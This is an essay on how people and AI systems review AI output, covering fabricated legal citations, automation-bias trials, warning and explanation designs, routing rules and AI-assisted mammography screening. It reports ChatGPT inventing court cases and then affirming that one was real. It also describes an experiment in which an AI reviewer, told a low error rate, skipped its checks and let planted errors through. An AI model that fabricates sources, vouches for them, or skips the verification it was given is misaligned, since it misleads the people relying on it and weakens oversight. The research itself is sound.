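A lawyer who asks a language model to draft a brief may get citations to cases that don't exist. Such citations keep reaching courts, even though they are easy to detect, unlike a wrong forecast about a defendant. The lawyer can search for each case in a legal database and, if it exists, read it to check that it supports the argument.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury submitted a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for legal research, and it had made up the decisions. When the lawyer asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT said it was. The second lawyer, who was admitted to practise in that court, read the brief for style and flow and signed it without looking up the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find them and told the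 judge, who fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Each lawyer had done something that resembled a check. The first asked the AI that had made the error to confirm its own output, so the answer provided no independent evidence. The second reviewed the writing, which was the part of the brief least likely to reveal the problem. A fabricated citation has a plausible name, court, date and page number, so it reads just like a real one. To catch it, someone has to look up every citation outside the document. After 20 searches that all turn up real cases, the next one will seem like a waste of time. When two people share the job, each may also assume that the other has done it.

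Looking up the case name catches only the crudest errors. A model can cite a real case for something the court never decided, or invent a quotation from it. Finding those errors requires reading the decision, which takes much longer and uses up some of the time AI saved. People who represent themselves may have no good legal database and no colleague to ask, so their filings may get no effective review before they reach the court.

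The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025, so the problem is common enough to trouble courts in many places. But the database can't be used to calculate how often AI makes up citations or how often lawyers catch them. It leaves out fabrications that lawyers removed before filing, those that neither the court nor the other side noticed, and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with AI, either.

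The count is a poor measure of how well lawyers review AI drafts. Suppose two law firms each produce 1,000 briefs with AI. At the first, 100 drafts contain a fabricated case and the lawyers catch 95 of them. At the second, ten drafts contain one and the lawyers catch five. Each firm files five bad briefs and would add the same number of entries to the database if judges noticed them all, but the first firm's lawyers caught 95% of the bad drafts and the second's caught 50%. A rising count could mean that lawyers have become careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges have started to check.

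## Design choices that change how many errors reviewers catch

A law firm that wants to catch more fabricated cases can have its software open the cited decision beside each citation. Lawyers then don't have to do the search they were skipping, which they would still have to do if the firm only told them to be careful. A bank can similarly change when the AI's answer appears on its loan officers' screens and how much work it takes to disagree with it. Any of these changes may affect how often reviewers catch the AI's errors, how often they wrongly override its correct answers, or both. Most trials report only an overall score, so it is often unclear which rate changed.

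### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring may be one reason the radiologists who saw a wrong category beside a breast X-ray so often chose that category themselves. The usual remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgement first, as the kidney doctors did in the trial with GPT-5. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis and hardly helped if they came afterwards.

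Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders directly. They gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then had to revise or keep them.

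Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The three-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This result doesn't show that seeing the AI first helps people catch its errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored about 87%, so doctors who followed it closely would usually do well. A sequence that encourages people to follow the AI will produce good scores in such a test, even if it makes them worse at rejecting bad advice.

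Answering first also has the advantage of recording what the reviewer thought without the AI. In the group that answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. The same changes can't be counted for the AI-first group because it has no record of what the doctors thought without the AI.

The trial also showed that the AI can anchor on the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. The researchers had told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers. A safer design would have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the reviewer's, then show the two side by side.

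The main drawback is that reviewers save little time if they have to judge every case from scratch. In this trial, the doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), though the difference could be due to chance. A bank could limit the extra time by hiding the AI's answer on only a sample of files.

### Warnings and traffic lights

Reviewers who get a general warning learn that the AI makes mistakes, but not where they are. The students at the flight console and those using the prescribing system had been given such warnings, and many still followed bad advice. Warnings may still help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that they made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. In one experiment, 93% of people who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't. But it is easier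 to notice that a tool makes errors than to correct a particular one.

A more specific warning can flag which outputs look doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers averaged the judgements of three language models from different families to produce each rating.

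The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, so it can't confirm the obvious explanation, that the signals helped physicians catch the planted errors. Green lights may instead have encouraged physicians to accept good advice on the three sound cases. Separate scores for flawed and sound cases would show where the gain came from. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points per flawed case. In the earlier trial of flawed advice, the errors seem to have lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points per flawed case, so the signals would have undone roughly half of that loss if the two trials are comparable.

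Even if the physicians caught more errors, the three models did some of the detecting. That is a legitimate way to raise a reviewer's sensitivity, but an error that all three models share will get a green light.

The traffic light would also be less reliable in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If half of 1,000 outputs are wrong, as in the trial, it gives 400 correct red lights and 50 false ones. If only 5% are wrong, as at the bank, it gives 40 correct red lights and 95 false ones. Officers who learn that seven in ten red lights are false may stop taking them seriously. The ten wrong outputs that get a green light may become harder to catch than with no signal.

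### Explanations and checkable evidence

An explanation can help a reviewer test an AI's answer, or it can just make the answer more convincing. Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: an answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The ranges below cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

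| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's first answer was right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer. They did better partly because they accepted more of its right answers, and partly because GPT-4 gave more right answers when it reasoned step by step. They followed its wrong answers about as often as radiologists who saw no reasoning, so the table doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors.

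Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the analysis included only cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong. It still did better in another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. There is little evidence about wrong answers, because GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong in each version.

The list did worst, even though it might be expected to encourage an open mind. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop looking for anything else. Both longer formats ran to about 200 words, compared with 63 for the plain answer.

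Step-by-step reasoning comes from the same model as the answer, so it may repeat the same mistake. At the bank, an officer who trusts the AI's figure for yearly income will accept the explanation that "the applicant's income is too low for a loan of this size." If the screen shows that figure next to an image of the payslip, the officer can spot an error in the figure in seconds. The assistant for default judgments took this approach by giving attorneys quotations from the file.

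A review by Liu and colleagues reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Checkable evidence is also limited, because the reviewer sees only the passages the system found. From a quotation, a reviewer can confirm that a document contains a date, but can't tell whether a later document changed that date.

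### What reviewers believe about the source

How easily reviewers reject a wrong answer may depend on who seems to have produced it. The clearest test comes from education. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the rest that an AI had.

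When the fair mark was 8, teachers' own marks differed from it by an average of 1.38 points if they believed a colleague had done the grading, and 1.58 points if they believed an AI had. After adjustment, the difference between the two groups was 0.30 points, which the researchers' headline figure expresses as a 22% larger gap for the AI group. When the fair mark was 2, teachers' beliefs about who had done the grading made no significant difference.

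The researchers suggest that strictness made the AI seem competent. This explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, and they gave those ratings after choosing their marks. *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's article about the study, stresses that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI, but the paper advises caution about the differences between groups.

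If loan officers behaved like these teachers, an AI's wrong refusals would be harder to correct than its wrong approvals, but marking is a very different task from lending. Hiding the source would be easy, but it would remove useful information, because a colleague and an AI tend to make different mistakes. It also would not have solved the larger problem in this experiment, which was that teachers were well over a point off on average with either label, although they only had to count the correct answers.

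### When the AI checks the person

At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, the clinical officer decides first and the AI then looks for mistakes. The officer therefore has no suggested answer to anchor on, but the AI's warnings help only if the officer acts on them.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda redesigned the tool after officers used the original button in only about 60% of visits. The software now checks the notes whenever an officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. This is called a soft block because the officer can dismiss the warning and keep the same plan.

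The timing of the check and the threshold for red alerts both mattered. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

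Managers also had to follow up on the alerts. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that officers at first failed to act on more than 35% of the critical ones, so managers tracked ignored alerts and coached the officers. Two patients died during the study, and both deaths were judged potentially preventable if the officer had followed the alerts. Korom and colleagues found that the tool's effect grew after Penda began encouraging its use.

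The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers had learned to avoid the mistakes. Officers may also have learned what to type to avoid an alert, which would not necessarily improve care.

In Penda's latest trial, published in June 2026, the tool improved officers' plans but had no clear effect on patients' health. One of its authors told NPR, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. The tool costs about four US cents per patient. Its effect on visit length is less clear. Sofi reports that the median visit in the 2025 study took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but Agweyu and colleagues found a median of 11 minutes in both groups of the later trial.

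The main weakness in that trial was that officers neglected good alerts. A green tick on a bad plan could cause a different harm by giving the officer a reason to stop thinking about it.

### An AI as the second reviewer

An organisation can also have one AI check another's work before a person sees it. The second AI doesn't get tired, but it may still skip the check. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, reviewed short financial briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief gave nine figures, and the researcher had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and a missed error as ten hours lost.

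In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 drafts contained an error. When the reviewer was told this rate, it looked up at least one figure in every draft and no errors got through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up seven fewer figures on average and checked nothing in 29 drafts. Wrong figures then remained in nine of the 12 flawed drafts (22.5% of all 40), so the catch rate fell from 100% to 25%.

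The reviewer had followed its instructions sensibly. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, while at the false error rate of 3%, skipping the check would lose an expected 18 minutes per draft. A warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified did not help significantly. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed and missed errors only when it didn't look, so a rule requiring a minimum number of lookups would probably have worked better than the warning. Full checking is expensive, however. In a separate test, the reviewer had no information about the error rate, checked every figure in 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. Using the drafter and reviewer together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

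The experiment tested one AI model, so it provides little evidence about people, but an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found a similar pattern in humans. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet they gave its predictions too little weight, partly because they overestimated their own judgement. A confident AI can therefore reduce people's effort without bringing their decisions much closer to its own.

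### Time and workload

*Counting the Bandages* also offers a simple model of how checking time affects the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer takes κ ("kappa") minutes on average to find an error that is present. If the search works like a random process with no memory, the chance of finding the error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

| Time spent on each case | Catch rate if κ is 5 minutes | Catch rate if κ is 2 minutes |
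|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33% | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 92% |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 99% |

A manager can raise the catch rate by giving reviewers more time or by making errors quicker to find, for example by placing the payslip next to the AI's income figure.

The model also implies when a reviewer should stop checking. Suppose catching an error saves H minutes of later trouble, net of the time needed to fix it. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an undetected error remains, multiplied by H/κ, is more than one, so the reviewer should stop when that chance falls to κ/H. If κ is 5 minutes and H is 590, this is about 0.85%.

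A more accurate AI shortens the check, from about 8.9 minutes when 5% of outputs are wrong to 4.3 minutes when 2% are, but 0.85% of outputs are still wrong afterwards in both cases because κ/H doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. The remaining error rate falls only once the AI's own error rate is below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile. Halving κ halves the remaining errors and, when 5% of outputs are wrong, also shortens the check to about 6.2 minutes.

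The model leaves out cases where reviewers wrongly override the AI, and it assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate and choose their own pace. In practice, most work through a queue that sets their pace. At four minutes per case, a reviewer with a κ of 5 minutes would catch only 55% of errors, however conscientious they were.

### The effort of rejecting

A reviewer may find an error and still let it through if rejecting it takes too much work. Suppose a loan officer can approve the AI's decision with one click, but must write a justification and get a manager's signature to change it. The officer will override the AI only when the evidence of an error is strong. In signal detection terms, the extra work raises the threshold for objecting, so the officer corrects fewer of the AI's errors and also overrides fewer of its correct decisions.

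As with the officer in the earlier example who objected less readily, this may reduce the number of wrong decisions, but it can increase total harm if missed errors are much worse than wrong overrides. A bank should decide which mistake it considers worse before making rejection harder or easier.

If reporting an error takes extra work, the organisation can also end up hearing about fewer errors, as may have happened when the health workers in Nigeria had to explain each error they reported. Requiring a reason for every approval too would make approving and reporting an error closer to equal work, but at 30 seconds each, giving reasons for 1,000 approvals would take more than eight hours.

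Soft blocks can let errors through if dismissing a warning is easier than reading it, as with the pop-up warnings before Citigroup's mistaken trade in 2022. Repeated interruptions make this worse. During testing at Penda, acknowledging one red alert could set off another check before the officer had finished typing, and inappropriate pop-ups kept appearing until engineers changed the trigger.

A bank could avoid most of this by asking officers for extra work only where it is likely to catch an error. If the income on the payslip doesn't match the figure the AI used, the software could require the officer to enter the correct income before approving the decision. Other files would still need only one click.

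## Which decisions to automate and which to send to a person

If most files need only one click from a loan officer, the bank may ask whether those files need an officer at all. To find out, it has to test the officer, the AI and the two together on the same applications.

### Human alone, AI alone and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed every difference in standard deviations to average results from very different tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

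When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two beat either alone by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
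| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. With the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

Comparison with the better of the person and the AI is a demanding test, because the researchers could see from the results which was better, whereas a bank has to know in advance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI, too few to show whether that works better.

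The diagnosis trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) fits the pattern. It gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and half had only the references. Both groups scored about 75%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Some of the doctors may never have got answers as good as those that scored 92% when the researchers tested GPT-4 alone. The researchers had refined their prompt before that test. The doctors wrote their own questions, and 29 of the 50 had used such tools less than once a month or never. The trial therefore doesn't show that the doctors saw the right answers and rejected them.

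*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a related trial, tested 92 doctors on deciding what to do for a patient rather than on diagnosis, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that the doctors with a chatbot did about as well as the chatbot alone.

For the latest pooled figures, published in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so more than nine in ten could not show whether adding a person improved on the AI's performance.

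Results were better in studies where the person and the AI divided the work, though those studies may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the data may be wrong. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so the AI systems tested are probably weaker than those now in use.

Newer comparisons also use real records instead of written cases. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that a reasoning model from OpenAI outperformed two experienced physicians on emergency department records from a Boston hospital. The records covered 76 patients, according to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*. On the information available at triage, the model was right in 67% of cases and the doctors in 50 to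 55%. With more information, the model was right in 82% and the doctors in 70 to 79%, so its lead over the better doctor shrank to about two patients.

### Do doctors now make strong systems worse?

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, argues that it soon will. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues contend that once an AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who is there to correct it is more likely to worsen its performance. They limit the claim to "cognitive" work such as taking a history, diagnosing and choosing treatment.

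Their case rests partly on the 2024 meta-analysis. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the rest of the evidence. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did not outperform the AI alone. Many studies have found that people, and experts most of all, override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose skill, which would widen the gap between them and the AI.

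Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated patients, as its authors acknowledge, but one trial involved real patients. When a voice-based AI adjusted their insulin, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin dosing is a narrow task, and blood sugar readings give frequent feedback, so the result may not extend to diagnosis. Two of the essay's four authors also have a financial interest in its conclusions. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

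John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, disagreed with the essay. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he said that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but that doesn't show whether the doctor makes the diagnosis more accurate.

Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects more directly that most of the studies measure steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and that medicine has often improved such steps without improving patients' health. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, in which officers' plans improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. The trial tested officers working with AI, so it isn't evidence against AI working alone, but it does show that better plans may not improve patients'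 health.

Written cases can also make AI look more capable than it would be in practice. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised what mattered, and warn against using their trial to justify diagnosis without a doctor. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models beat human comparators in 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced. Many of those studies tested outdated models, so the share would probably be higher today.

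Emanuel and colleagues are probably right about a doctor who reviews every output of a clearly superior system and has no extra information. But an AI that does better on average can still do worse than the doctor on some group of patients. If the hospital can recognise those patients in advance, it can send them to the doctor and leave the rest to the AI.

### How routing works

A routing rule determines which cases the AI handles and which go to a person. In the simplest version, the AI gives each case an answer and a confidence score. Answers that score above a threshold set by the organisation take effect automatically, and the rest wait for a reviewer. The organisation can also send some cases to a person whatever the score because a mistake would be expensive, as a bank might do for every loan above $100,000.

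Suppose the bank's AI decides 1,000 applications. Its error rate is 1% on the 800 it is confident about and 15% on the 200 it is uncertain about. An officer who reviews a decision catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct decisions.

| Applications | Wrong decisions without review | Wrong decisions with review |
|---|---|---|
| 800 confident | 8 | 42.8 |
| 200 uncertain | 30 | 20.5 |
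| All 1,000 | 38 | 63.3 |

The AI alone makes 38 errors. If the officer reviews every application, the total rises to about 63, because on the applications the AI is confident about, the officer would correct about five errors and turn about 40 good decisions into bad ones. If the officer reviews only the uncertain applications, about 29 errors remain (8 + 20.5), and the officer has a fifth as many files to read.

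By the formula for the remaining error rate, reviewing a group of cases reduces errors only if the AI's error rate in that group is above f/(c + f). For this officer, that is 7.7%. If an AI error does k times as much harm as a wrong override, the break-even rate falls to

f/(kc + f)

| Harm from an AI error, compared with a wrong override | Review a group if the AI's error rate in it is above |
|---|---|
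| Equal | 7.7% |
| Twice as bad | 4.0% |
| Five times as bad | 1.6% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.8% |

When an AI error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, reviewing even the applications on which the AI's confidence is high reduces harm, but only slightly. If each wrong override counts as one unit of harm, routing leaves about 209 units and full review leaves about 200, so the bank would pay for 800 extra reviews to reduce the harm by 4%.

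These figures assume that the officer does equally well on both groups, but the applications that make the AI uncertain may be difficult for people too. If the officer catches fewer than about 28% of the AI's errors among the uncertain files and still wrongly changes 5% of its correct decisions, routing produces more errors than the AI alone. But 15% of the files the officer sees now contain an error, up from 3.8%, and people are better at finding things that are more common.

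In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) object that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the most difficult ones and erodes their expertise. They don't measure either effect, but managers should allow for the harder caseload when they plan staffing, because a fifth of the files may take far more than a fifth of the time. An officer who never sees an ordinary application may also forget what one looks like.

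### Learning to defer

A confidence score measures how sure the AI is, not whether the officer would do better. A method called learning to defer compares the two. Developers collect past cases for which they know the AI's answer, the person's answer and the right answer, and use them to train a model that predicts whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right about a new case. If the model predicts that the person is, the system passes the case to them. Developers can also add a penalty for using the person's time, so that the system doesn't pass on a case for a small expected gain. In some versions, they train the AI and this model together, which lets the AI specialise in the cases it will keep.

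Suppose 100 of the bank's 200 uncertain applications come from self-employed people and 100 from people with almost no credit history, and the AI gets 15 wrong in each group. The officer can read the self-employed applicants' bank statements, and so catches 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes only 2% of its correct decisions. The officer has little information about the other applicants, and so catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 8% of the correct decisions.

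Review by the officer cuts errors among self-employed applicants from 15 to 4.7 but raises errors among the others from 15 to 15.8. A plain threshold sends both halves to the officer. A system that has learned to defer would send only the self-employed, which would reduce total errors from 28.5 to 27.7 with half the reviews. It could also send the officer cases the AI is confident about, if people have done better than the AI on similar cases before.

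The method needs far more data than a threshold does. A lender can't easily supply it, since it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. How the method divides cases between the machine and people also depends on the officers whose decisions it was trained on, so the lender would have to retrain it after a large change in staff or after giving officers new information.

### Confident errors reach nobody

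Eight of the 28.5 errors that remain with routing are decisions the AI was confident about. No officer sees them, so training officers better or giving them more time for review can't reduce these errors.

How many errors escape in this way depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. All eight had almost the same accuracy when judged against human coders' labels, from 68.2 to 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to each version, sending an answer to a reviewer if its confidence score was below 0.99.

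The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the version. With the standard instructions it flagged 36.0%, and the unflagged answers were 83.6% accurate, but about a third of the answers that disagreed with the human label would still have gone through without review. With instructions to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9% and missed nearly all the disagreements.

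The problem was partly technical, because the software sometimes took the score from a point in the text before the model had reached an answer. An organisation could easily make the same mistake, and checking overall accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

Trusting several versions of a model when they agree does not solve the problem. All eight versions gave the same topic for 908 questions, and that topic differed from the human label for 191 of them. Some questions fit more than one topic, so not all 191 are clear errors, but they show that versions of one model can all give the same confident answer when a person would dispute it.

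Toma and Yusupov suggest a separate program that flags patients unlike those in the AI's training data. This could catch some errors the AI makes with high confidence, since the program doesn't depend on that confidence. To find the rest, someone has to audit a random sample of the automated cases.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

Routing can also reduce the number of people who look at a case while keeping at least one. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that arrangement or to one in which software first scored the scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image.

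About 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which explains almost all of the fall in workload.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The figures for cancers found and for workload come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez describes.

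| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, which they narrowly did. But the data are also compatible with no difference or a modest increase, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* overstates the interval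 cancer result in its title.

The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (P = 0.031), but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening and only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

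The trial is strong evidence that this arrangement can nearly halve the reading without missing many more cancers. The AI group had both the routing and the marks on the images, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from each. A breast imaging specialist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) adds that the trial tested one AI system in one country, with radiologists of moderate to high experience. A radiologist also still read every scan and could catch a cancer that the software had scored as low-risk. Gommers told The ASCO Post that, for this reason, the results do not support replacing radiologists.

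### Scans that no person reads

In a Spanish trial, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues applied two strategies in parallel to the scans of 31,301 women (*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, 2026). One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk scans by itself, and radiologists read only about a third of the total, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

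France's Institut national du cancer (2026) summarises the results. The AI strategy cut the workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, so it did not meet the trial's criterion for being no worse on recalls. Detection and recall rates both rose with ordinary digital mammograms. Both stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

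This saves more work than MASAI's approach, but no person can catch the AI's confident errors. A woman whose cancer the AI misses gets no further check until her next screening or her first symptoms. Because the Spanish researchers had every scan read both ways, they could identify cancers that the AI missed and the radiologists found. They would need to follow the women for longer to count the cancers that both missed.

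The threshold determines how many cancers go unread. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an early feasibility study, tested this on 2,652 existing scans, 653 of which showed cancer. Clearing every scan that the software scored 5 or less would have cut the reading by 47% but left 7% of the cancers unread. A threshold of 2 would have cut the reading by only 17% and left 1% unread. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, 700 of whom have cancer, the higher threshold would leave 49 cancers unread and the lower one seven. Radiologists would miss some of these anyway, and newer software should do better at both thresholds.

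Human reviewers can miss more than the AI does. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* describes a set of chest X-rays in which an AI detected 98% of the abnormal scans and radiologists only 48%. The AI flagged scans as abnormal very readily, so it correctly cleared just 38% of the normal scans, compared with the radiologists' 96%. A hospital could let such a system clear the scans it classifies as normal and have radiologists read the rest. This would remove less than two-fifths of the radiologists' reading, but few abnormal scans would go unread.

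A system for detecting diabetic eye disease has already passed a trial with no specialist checking its output. Sánchez describes a test on 900 people with diabetes in which it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. An eye specialist can correct a false alarm after a referral, but the roughly 13% of patients with the disease whom the system misses go home reassured. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what care they would otherwise get. The system is a large improvement on no eye examination at all, though it may be worse than seeing a specialist every year.

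### A procedure for choosing

An organisation can use the same few facts to decide how to handle each type of case.

1. **Check how much time there is.** If a decision must take effect before a person could examine the evidence, a reviewer can't help. A bank has about a second to accept or block a card payment, so it can only choose what the AI does when it is unsure. Blocking the payment and asking the customer to confirm it is usually easier to undo than letting it through.

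2. **Measure who does better.** The organisation should test the person, the AI and the two together on the same real cases, and keep the results for each type of case separate. It can't borrow the answer from another organisation. A US car lender's automated system outperformed its underwriters, while judges in Wisconsin set less unnecessary bail than the algorithm would have.

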